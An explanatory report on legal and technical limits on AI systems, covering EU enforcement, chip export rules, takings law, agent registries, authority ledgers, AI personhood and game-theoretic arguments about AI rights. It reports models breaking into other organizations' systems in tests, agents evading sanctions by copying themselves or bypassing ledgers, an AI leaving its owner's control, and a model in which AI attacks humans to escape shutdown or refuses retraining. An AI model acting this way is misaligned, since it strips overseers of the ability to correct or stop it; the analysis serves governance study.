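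Enforcement therefore works by punishing the provider, and the model keeps running until the provider acts. If the €10 billion company earned €2 billion of its revenue in the EU, a single fine of €300 million could cost it less than leaving the market. The deterrent effect would depend on whether the company expected further fines and how much it minded a public fight with a regulator.

The Commission has held its enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to August 29. In October, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin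 that month or in January, though a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked questions and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk.

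### A license to use chips the operator already owns

The US rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers also restricts the chips' owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and it took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there.

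The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's existing measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data center in Japan with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, but renting out 800 would exceed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that networked sites count together if they share their work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by spreading one customer across several linked buildings.

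The same limit applies after the chips arrive. If a data center begins with permitted customers and later crosses the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for chips it may have bought and installed years before, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The agency counts the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covers, although the chips have not been moved or sold. The owner may still rent the chips to everyone else. It may also serve the restricted companies above the threshold if the computing is only for a tool that ranks or suggests products or content, such as an online shop's recommendations, and the arrangement is reported to the agency.

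The rule puts pressure on a foreign data center mostly through its operator's need for more chips, since American inspectors cannot easily watch the site and nothing in the rule makes a chip stop working. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the agency will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. This gives the exporter a strong reason not to sell to that operator. The pressure will probably work better on an operator that plans to expand than on one that already has all the chips it wants.

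The law firm also doubts that the agency has the authority for all of this. The agency used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The agency also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this business. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this position as a surprise to many companies that thought renting was lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". If those claims are correct, some operators could be liable for rentals they made before the new rule existed.

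### When a restriction counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts have extended this to some restrictions that leave the owner with title. Musser (2026), a law student at New York University who formerly researched AI policy, explains how courts decide whether a restriction is a taking in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. A regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of a property is automatically a taking. If some use remains, the court weighs three factors.

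The United States Supreme Court set the rule for total loss in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986 to build houses on. In 1988, the state barred any permanent dwelling there. Lucas still owned the lots and could keep others off them, but he argued that they had no economic use left. The Court held that a total loss requires compensation unless the owner never had the right to use the land in the barred way, for example because that use would have been a nuisance under older law. The majority accepted that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value might recover nothing, while one who loses all of it is paid in full.

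The three factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. Courts ask:

- how much economic value the restriction removes;
- how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
- what character the government's action has, and in particular how much it resembles an outright seizure.

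Musser says the meaning of the last factor is often mysterious. The railway company lost. It could still run the station at a profit and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

A year later, in *Andrus v. Allard*, the Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those that traders had lawfully acquired before the ban. The traders could still keep, exhibit or give away the objects. The Court reasoned that losing one strand of a full bundle of property rights is not in itself a taking. This reasoning helps a government that wants to restrict a single use of an AI model.

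### One forbidden use, or all of them

A hypothetical developer's model earns $100 million a year, including $10 million from probing clients' software for security flaws. The developer would keep the model's weights whether an order forbade only that service or forbade anyone to run the model for any purpose.

| | Order against security work | Order against all use |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | 10% of revenue | All revenue, though perhaps not all value |
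| Investment-backed expectations | Weak claim, because developers expect some rules on hacking tools | Stronger claim, unless the danger was foreseeable |
| Character of the action | Ordinary safety regulation | Still regulation, but closer to a seizure |
| Likely result | No compensation | Unsettled |

Even the total ban might not trigger the rule for total loss, because model weights are not land. The *Lucas* opinion said that owners of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it economically worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, two federal appeals judges agreed that a law forcing tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients was invalid, but disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applies beyond land. One thought the disclosure was a total loss of a trade secret. The other would have kept the rule for land and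 found a taking under the three factors instead.

It is also unclear what property the developer would claim to have lost. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as private property, and Musser thinks that trade secret law can protect model weights. But a ban on running the model wouldn't destroy the trade secret as publication would, because the weights would stay secret. The developer might still sell them to a buyer in a country where the ban doesn't apply. If the order prevented that too, the government could argue that the relevant property is the developer's whole business. If the developer had five equally valuable models and one was banned, the loss would then be 20% of the property's value rather than 100%. *Penn Central* supports looking at the property as a whole, but courts have yet to decide what counts as the whole for a family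 of AI models.

The length of a ban also matters. In a 2002 Lake Tahoe case, the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building as an automatic taking, partly because land recovers its value once a temporary ban ends. An AI model might have almost no commercial value after 32 months, so its developer could reasonably argue that a temporary ban on AI is more like a permanent ban on building. The government could answer that the model was dangerous. Musser notes that the government can take property in an emergency without compensating the owner, and that states have traditionally had more room to regulate property to protect public health. It is unclear whether either exception covers a model that might help somebody build a weapon but has not yet done so.

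A restriction can stay in force after a successful claim for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. The tobacco law failed completely, partly because it did not provide a way to pay the companies. Musser advises legislators to include a compensation procedure so that a court can order payment without striking down the rule.

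AI companies may find it easier to challenge a law that demands information than one that limits use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law takes trade secrets. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI has appealed. A law requiring more detailed disclosure could destroy valuable property without limiting what a company may do with its model. Musser suggests that regulators consider performance rules, which a company can meet while keeping its methods secret.

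### Taking half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies. He argues that they built their models from the books, code, art and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, so the wealth should benefit everyone. He also argues that a few billionaires should not control such an important technology. Restrictions on use do little about either complaint. A developer barred from selling security services keeps its profits on everything else, and its owners still make every decision that the restriction doesn't cover. A government with half the shares would get half the dividends and a vote on all those decisions.

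*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by the law professor Ilya Somin, argues that seizing half of the firms' stock would plainly be a taking, because stock is private property just as a house is. Sanders calls the measure a "one-time 50 percent tax", which is probably his best legal defense, since Congress has broad power to tax and courts very rarely find that a tax is a taking. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but replies that a tax does not usually aim to give the government control of the thing it taxes. If this measure counted as a tax, he argues, the government could take over any business by calling the seizure a tax.

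The Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports Somin's position. A federal program to keep raisin prices up required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court held that this was a taking. It acknowledged that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much, but would have faced the more lenient test for regulation.

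Somin's objections to the policy are more debatable. Somin argues that nearly everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so Sanders's reasoning could justify confiscating almost anything. But few other products depend so directly on copying other people's work in bulk. Somin's remedy for people whose work the companies used illegally is to sue for damages, which may help a novelist but offers little to someone whose old forum posts ended up in the training data. Somin also fears that public ownership would concentrate power in the hands of politicians, including ones Sanders's supporters detest, and thinks competition already limits what the companies' owners can do. Somin would restrict dangerous uses of AI, such as some in warfare and surveillance, without changing who owns the companies.

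If a court did find a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares. If it paid the market price, the public would gain a say in how the companies are run but not the windfall that is half of what Sanders wants.

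## Applying legal limits to a learned system

The Ashbury company escaped its contract for a Belgian railway because judges declared the contract void. The declaration was enough because the contractor's claim for payment existed only in law, but it could not have removed track that workers had already laid. Similarly, a court can rule that an AI agent's purchase orders bind nobody, so suppliers cannot enforce them. But a ruling that the agent has no power to delete files will not stop its next delete command from working.

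### What a ruling can undo

Legal incapacity works against acts that take effect only if someone else recognizes them, but it does little against acts with physical effects, which for software include any change to data.

| What the purchasing agent does | What declaring the act void achieves | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a contract for 200 valves | The supplier cannot enforce it | The declaration itself, if nothing has been shipped or paid |
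| Applies to transfer the company's warehouse to a stranger | The land registry refuses, or corrects its records | The registry's own check |
| Pays $400 to the wrong firm | The company can demand the money back, if the firm can repay it | A payment service that refuses the transfer |
| Emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger | Nothing, since the stranger now has them | A database that does not return bank details |
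| Deletes the only copy of the supplier database | Nothing | No permission to delete, and a backup |

Where title to land passes only by registration, the land registry can block a prohibited transfer by refusing to register it. A file system, however, carries out any command that has the right permissions, without checking whether a court order forbids it.

People under legal limits can also do irreversible things. For example, a woman whose guardian controls the sale of her house can still burn it down. The law tolerates this risk because few people would do it and the police can arrest those who try. But an AI agent's work consists largely of acts that take effect immediately, several times a second, and the agent has no assets that a victim could claim. Legal incapacity is therefore most useful for an agent as a backup to the payment service's check, covering orders that never reach it.

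Such a rule also has to apply to the right party. Software already makes trades and contracts for people, and laws such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognize those contracts without treating the software as a person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. The purchasing agent therefore has no contracts of its own for a court to void. The court would have to hold that the company is not bound, and a supplier that had already shipped the valves would have to pay to get them back.

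### Software as the restricted party

Courts usually assume that the party they restrict is a single individual whose abilities they can roughly judge and who would prefer to avoid punishment. Any of these assumptions may be wrong for a learned system.

A judge in a guardianship case can hear from doctors about what the person can manage, but evaluators of a model can report only the abilities their tests brought out. Anthropic's audits did not reveal what two of its models would do in the misconfigured security exercises, and a little further training can restore an ability that a model seemed to have lost. A legal limit on a model is therefore safer as a list of permitted acts, for the same reason that a permission scope is.

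The people in charge of a learned system can change it directly, which a court can't do to a dangerous driver it sends on a course. A developer can retrain a model, and a company can rewrite its agent's instructions in a minute. Leibo and colleagues suggest that reform may be the most important purpose of sanctions on AI, and compare a sanction to the feedback that corrects a model in training. Being able to edit the system makes reform easier, although retraining often changes behavior only in situations like those it covered. Edits are also easy to reverse. If the company restores last month's version of its agent after a crash, it brings back any faults fixed since then and may bring back permissions it has withdrawn.

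Punishing the system is less promising, because a fine deters only someone who expects it, minds losing the money and can change course. An agent trained to complete purchases may not mind losing money, though some writers argue that letting AI systems own property would give them something to lose. A fine on the company is more likely to work, because its managers do mind and can change the agent. Taking a faulty system out of service works whatever the system wants, as long as no copy stays in use.

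### A sanctioned agent under a new name

Human accountability depends on what Leibo and colleagues call identity friction. People cannot easily change their faces, fingerprints or relationships, so a banned trader who returns under a false name risks being recognized. Software has no such friction. If a group of suppliers bans the purchasing agent for placing false orders, a copy with a new key could be ordering from them a minute later. Any institution that penalizes agents therefore has to create friction artificially, and Leibo and colleagues outline two ways to do it.

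Under the individualist approach, each agent has a persistent, non-transferable identifier. A registrar verifies the identity of the human operator, if there is one, records a fingerprint of the agent's code and may require a deposit. An agent that causes harm loses its registration and its deposit, and the registrar or the courts pursue the operator. Similar agents that have done nothing wrong continue operating.

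The relational approach instead identifies an agent by its position among others. The registrar asks who created the agent, which organization it belongs to and who has agreed to supervise it, and may also ask whether its peers accept it. After a violation, the agent faces the heaviest penalty, but its supervisors may face extra monitoring, its peers may be put on probation, and later agents from the same lineage get closer scrutiny. A copy cannot easily start over because it would need new sponsors willing to risk punishment for what it does.

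Suppose the purchasing agent has eighteen copies and one of them cheats a supplier. Under individual registration, the registrar removes only that copy. This is the right response if the cause was a planted message that only that copy read. But if the cause lies in the weights, which all eighteen share, the other seventeen are just as likely to cheat and can keep operating. Relational registration would put all eighteen under suspicion, but it might also penalize a harmless maintenance agent with the same supervisor. Shared punishment also gives an organization a reason to hide violations as well as to prevent them.

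The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. If an operator gains $5,000 each time its agent cheats, is caught half the time, and keeps the money even when caught, a deposit of less than $10,000 leaves cheating profitable on average. That sum would be trivial for a large company but might keep a small one out of the market. Code fingerprints change with every update, so a registrar has to decide whether an updated agent is the old one or a new one, and the operator of a banned agent will always want it treated as new. Leibo and colleagues suggest that sanctioned operators might be allowed to create new agents only on probation.

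Both approaches rely on other parties to turn unregistered agents away. Leibo and colleagues expect the companies that supply the underlying models to do much of this, since they are few and easy to identify. These companies could check an agent's credentials before letting it use a model, but they could not check an agent running on downloaded weights and its own processors. Compliant services could still refuse to deal with that agent, but it could turn to anyone willing to ignore the register. Leibo and colleagues also worry that poor people would sell their identities to AI systems, which could use them to evade sanctions.

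A ban can also apply to a legal entity instead of the software. Arbel and colleagues point out that an ordinary corporation remains the same legal actor even after every part of it has been replaced. If an AI-run corporation were banned from a market, the ban would cover every model and copy it used. Its owners could set up another corporation to evade the ban, but registries, banks and courts have long experience with that tactic. For the purchasing agent, whose company already exists and can be sued, placing the legal limit on the company seems most practical.

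### One budget for a changing population

Registration establishes which agent is acting, but it does not prevent a limit from multiplying when an agent is copied. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that can rewrite their own code, split into several versions and return to earlier ones. In its opening example, an agent that may spend up to 100 units produces two successors. Each successor passes every check on its own and receives the original limit, so together they can spend 200. Each check is correct, but the limit is wrongly treated as a feature of the software and is therefore copied along with the code.

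Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents that treats authority like money in an account. It calls each version of an agent a generation and enforces one rule at all times:

money already spent + budgets of all active generations ≤ original grant.

When a generation splits, the ledger cancels its authority and activates its successors in a single step. Their budgets together may not exceed whatever it had left. The purchasing agent's $10,000 could then pass through a population as follows:

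| Event | Spent so far | Budgets of active generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company authorizes generation A | $0 | A: $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A buys parts for $2,000 | $2,000 | A: $8,000 | $10,000 |
| A splits into B and C | $2,000 | B: $5,000, C: $3,000 | $10,000 |
| B buys parts for $4,000 | $6,000 | B: $1,000, C: $3,000 | $10,000 |
| The company replaces B with a copy of A's old code, called D | $6,000 | D: $1,000, C: $3,000 | $10,000 |

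If B and C had each inherited A's original limit, they could have spent $20,000 between them, on top of the $2,000 A had already spent. D has exactly the same code as A but inherits only the $1,000 B had left. A system that identified agents by their code alone might have treated D as A and restored A's old budget.

The ledger activates the new version and cancels the old one in a single step. If it activated the new version first, a crash before it canceled the old one would leave both able to spend. The ledger also records the full ancestry of every generation. If the company finds that A was compromised from the start, it can revoke the authority of all A's descendants, including C and D, even though A retired long ago. If a descendant was offline when this happened, the ledger still blocks its next action, because the ledger checks authority rather than leaving the check to the agent.

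Permissions that are harmless separately could also become harmful together if a program that merges B's and C's code inherited both sets. Zhu and Wang's protocol has no operation for merging authority. Developers may combine the code freely, but the merged program needs either one parent's authority or a new grant from outside the old lineage. A new version also cannot approve itself or rely on approval from other agents under the same control.

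The guarantee has ten assumptions, two of which would be especially difficult to meet. Every action that matters must pass through a service that consults the ledger, and the ledger must hold a complete record of which generation came from which. An unregistered copy gets no budget of its own, and one that borrowed its parent's credentials would use up its parent's budget. But a copy could still spend through a route that bypasses the ledger, such as a logged-in browser. The protocol also doesn't stop agents from running or copying themselves, and like Zhu and Wang's revocation protocol, it doesn't undo completed purchases.

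Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 32 cases with each of two versions of the software, and all 64 results matched what they had specified in advance. A separate checker rejected all 28 records that they had deliberately altered. They also connected the protocol to one modified version from each of two public self-modifying systems. These tests show that the code follows the design, but not how well it would resist real attackers. The prototype also does not yet verify the identity of whoever sends it a request.

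The prototype is also stricter than most companies would want. Two active generations cannot hold the same named permission, so B and C could not both have a general permission to place orders. The company would have to divide it, for instance by supplier. Dividing permissions this way makes sense for an agent that splits once a month, but is awkward for one that starts twenty helpers every morning.

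### Partial legal status

A ledger can enforce a limit without changing the legal status of AI. Some legal scholars still want to change that status, mainly so that people harmed by an AI agent have a party to claim against. Their proposals differ on what the system could own and what it would owe.

| Status | Could the system hold assets? | What would limit it? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
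| Property only | No | Its owner's instructions and duties | The owner, user or maker |
| Partial legal capacity | Only if its function required it | The list of capacities the law grants | Depends on those capacities |
| Duties without personhood | A fund set aside for claims | Its own legal duties | The fund |
| Chartered Autonomous Entity | Yes | Its mandate | The entity, from its own property |

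Partial legal capacity, or *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, comes from German law. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, explains that it covers entities that have legal capacity only where a specific rule grants it. Examples include an unborn child and a company not yet registered. In 2020, the legal scholar Schirmer proposed extending it to AI systems as far as their role as "sophisticated servants" requires. The purchasing agent might then have the capacity only to receive offers and conclude purchases for the company.

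This is the reverse of limited guardianship, because the system starts with no legal capacities and lawmakers have to justify each one they add. That suits a system whose abilities nobody fully knows. Lawmakers also would not have to explain why an AI system has no right to vote or to a minimum wage.

Mocanu identifies a weakness already seen in company law. A system's capacities depend on its written function, which someone could draft as broadly as companies once drafted their purposes. Mocanu suggests public registers of each system's functions and capacities. Lawyers defined the concept of partial legal capacity in the 1930s, and the idea that legal capacity can be divided then served to justify taking rights from Jews in Germany one at a time. An AI system is not in a comparable position, but this history is a reason for care in writing a general doctrine of partial persons into law.

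Other scholars would impose duties on AI agents without granting them personhood. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) models its approach on certain Spanish bodies, such as associations of apartment owners, that are not legal persons but have tax numbers, hold their own assets, and can be sued or fined. An AI agent could similarly have a tax number, a developer or administrator as its legal representative, and a fund for paying fines and damages, such as computing credit held in escrow. If the agent repeatedly attempted unlawful acts, a regulator could withdraw its license to use computing power or put it under a trustee.

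The fund is essential because victims could not collect damages from a system that had duties but no assets. Chesterman points out that making a self-driving car liable for its own accidents is an empty formality if the car owns nothing. So even this proposal includes a kind of property, though it exists for the benefit of claimants.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart and reassemble, which allows for a fuller status, the Chartered Autonomous Entity. Such an entity could own property but would have to keep to its mandate. If it were chartered to maintain a town's flood sensors, for example, it could own the sensors, earn fees and pay for repairs, but it could not invest its savings in real estate, even to pay for better sensors. This extends the ultra vires doctrine to AI, along with the doctrine's limits. A court could void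 the purchase of a building but could not undo the opening of a floodgate, so preventing that would require building the mandate into the gate's controls.

### Companies run by AI

Of the proposals a legislature may soon consider, Delaware's "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, comes closest to a chartered entity. Its backers wrote in Fortune (2026) that an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and that the company could own property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name. A single member, either a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the state would first test such companies for 30 months, with participants chosen by officials. Each company would need a minimum amount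 of capital and guardrails encoded in it before it started work. It would also have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027.

The draft does not restrict an artificial intelligence company (AIC) to a particular mandate. According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. Its limits would therefore be the encoded guardrails and its capital, and the capital limits what victims can recover more than what the company can do. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is concerned about "outsourcing liability". Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, replies that the aim is to define who is liable. Both could be right, since a law can specify exactly who is liable and still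 leave victims without full compensation. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Frank Burns, a state representative, expects the liability protection to encourage the use of riskier models. In October, a committee of the US House of Representatives demanded the state's documents on the plan.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a structure that would keep more responsibility with people. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a human-controlled holding company would own that company and be ultimately liable for it. The owners could change or end the arrangement. Brensing says a pilot using ordinary European limited companies is in development, so the structure may not need a new law. It would protect outsiders better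 than Delaware's draft as long as the holding company has money of its own.

### The case for treating AI only as property

In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) argues that the law should treat AI systems as tools and apply ordinary product liability to them. On this view, legal personhood would help developers argue that their product's acts are not their own. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) calls the same concern "responsibility laundering", a phrase it takes from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant.

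Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay. The airline would have had a better argument if the chatbot had been a legal person, even one with no money to pay the customer.

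Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. Chesterman would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm. The financial security would serve much of the purpose of the Spanish-style fund without giving the system any legal status.

Existing property rules also cover some cases that seem to need new ones. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that leaves its parent company's control, develops medical software from the parent's patents and keeps the profits. Under existing rules, the AI could not form a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. The parent could claim the value of the business as soon as it discovered what had happened, because the software depended entirely on the parent's patents.

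An agent whose owner is dead or unknown is a harder case. Leibo and colleagues expect such agents to be common, since owners die and shell companies can hide who they are. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused when its owner is out of reach. In their view, the law treats the ship as a person to solve a practical problem, and they would treat ownerless AI the same way.

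Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that a case "against" an object gives a court authority over the object, whoever owns it, without making the object responsible for anything. An American court in 1828 heard a case named *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* without treating the wine as a person. If they are right, a court could use property rules to seize an ownerless agent's money and stop its processors. They do not conclude that AI should be property forever, because they expect that treating some future systems as objects will force courts into contradictory rulings, for instance when people try to leave an inheritance to a robot companion.

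Technical rules could also keep ownerless agents from operating for long. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which every agent must be attached to a legal person, and nobody can register one that acts only on its own behalf. If an agent's owner disappears, the agent loses its authority when its credential expires or when it has gone too long without contacting its principal, and every service in the system then refuses it. This answers most of the argument for making ownerless agents legal persons, but only among participating services. An agent with its own cryptocurrency and a willing host could keep running outside the system, and making it a legal person would not bring it back into the system.

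### Ohio's House Bill 469

Some American legislators want to rule out AI personhood in advance. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Thaddeus Claggett, the bill's sponsor, told WVXU that the widely mocked marriage ban matters less than keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills*, 2026).

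The bill would rule out a Chartered Autonomous Entity in Ohio, and apparently a Spanish-style fund too if the AI system itself were liable. It would also bar an AI from the manager's role that Delaware's draft would give it. It would hardly affect the purchasing agent, which owns nothing and works under the company's authority. Like any legal incapacity, a ban on owning property works best where a bank or a registry enforces it. An AI system that held the only key to a digital wallet could still spend the money, even though it would have no title to it under the bill.

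Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states where similar bills have passed or are pending. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to stop companies from blaming the software when their self-driving cars crash. Supporters of limited personhood also want victims to have somebody to hold responsible. They disagree with Maynard mainly about whether victims will always be able to find a responsible human or company.

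House Bill 469 has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, all in October and November 2025, at which the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill and the industry group TechNet opposed it. Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said after the November 2026 election that none of the eight AI bills there was ready for a vote, News 5 Cleveland reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December to pass the bill before the two-year session ends. If they don't, someone will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

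## Whether keeping property gives a system reason to accept limits

Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to own anything. Some writers want the law to let them own property, because they think a system with something to lose would be less dangerous. If they are right, a restricted system that keeps its property might be less inclined to fight the restriction. Their arguments concern future systems that own money or computing power themselves, which the purchasing agent does not.

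### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. They assume that such systems respond to incentives, but not that they are conscious.

Under present law, a company may delete or retrain any system it owns. It has good reason to do so if the system spends processor time on a goal of its own, since a replacement that shares more of the company's goals would be worth more. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI, who can each attack the other or leave it alone. A human "attack" includes shutdown, retraining and total control. The payoffs are in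 arbitrary units:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same goes for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with further punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

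A law against deleting AIs would help only under some payoffs. Suppose that, with penalties for mistreatment, humans get 3,500 from exploiting an obedient AI and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. They would then get less than the 3,000 available from leaving an obedient AI alone, so the arrangement would collapse. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honoring a protection that lowers their own payoff.

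### How trade changes the game

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for processor time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001. That is more than it could have gained from a single attack, which would end the trade.

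They say that if the players value later gains less than earlier ones, trade needs more rounds to be worth more than attacking. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than a successful attack. For trade to be worth more than the attack, each exchange would have to be worth more than 5 before discounting. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument requires trade to be valuable and likely to last.

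Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will trade only if it expects the other to do the same. An AI that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting rights early, before any AI is dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is only weak evidence about an AI, which may come to need nothing from humans.

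The rights they would grant are those that make trade possible:

| Right | Would they grant it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To make and enforce contracts | Yes | Each side can rely on the other to deliver |
| To hold property | Yes | Otherwise anyone could take what the AI earned |
| To sue over harm | Yes | Otherwise people could force a bad deal on the AI by threatening to destroy it |
| To vote and take part in politics | Left open | It might protect AIs' property from extreme taxes, or only move money between groups |
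| To improve itself | No | A sudden gain in power could undermine the peace |
| To copy itself freely | No | Copies could soon outnumber people and act together |
| To keep its activities private | No | People could no longer judge how powerful it was |

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to these rights. A law might bar AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and require them to log how they use computing power. An AI with property could be fined for a breach or barred from certain transactions, much as a lawyer can lose a license for misconduct. Their proposal therefore combines property with limits on powers, and relies on the property to help enforce the limits.

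*Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a broader approach that would give AI agents the autonomy they ask for, including ownership of themselves. A system that owned itself could presumably refuse retraining, which would remove one of the main ways to limit it.

### The fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein's argument works only while AIs want something from people. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for peace that could outlast the need for human labor. Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who fear losing their property also stop working and investing. Assadi cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and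 factories and industrial output fell by 80%, though a civil war was also under way.

If AIs held property under the same laws as people, any that seized human property would give other AIs reason to fear for theirs. This would hold even if people did no useful work and lived on rents and dividends. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that AIs could rob people for being useless and spare every AI that still worked. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would expect newer models to make them useless too, so they would not want to set that precedent.

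Assadi accepts that the argument works only under certain conditions:

- **Progress is gradual.** AIs then spend a long time working within human institutions and come to depend on them. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves without needing more chips.
- **There are many separate AIs.** A single dominant AI would have no equals to alarm.
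- **They don't coordinate perfectly.** If AIs could reliably agree to rob people and never each other, none of them would need to fear being next.

The second condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies of one model could act as a single party if they shared a goal and could coordinate. They also find it plausible that only one AI will matter when human-level AI first arrives. Having only one AI that matters would fit their two-player game but undermine Assadi's argument.

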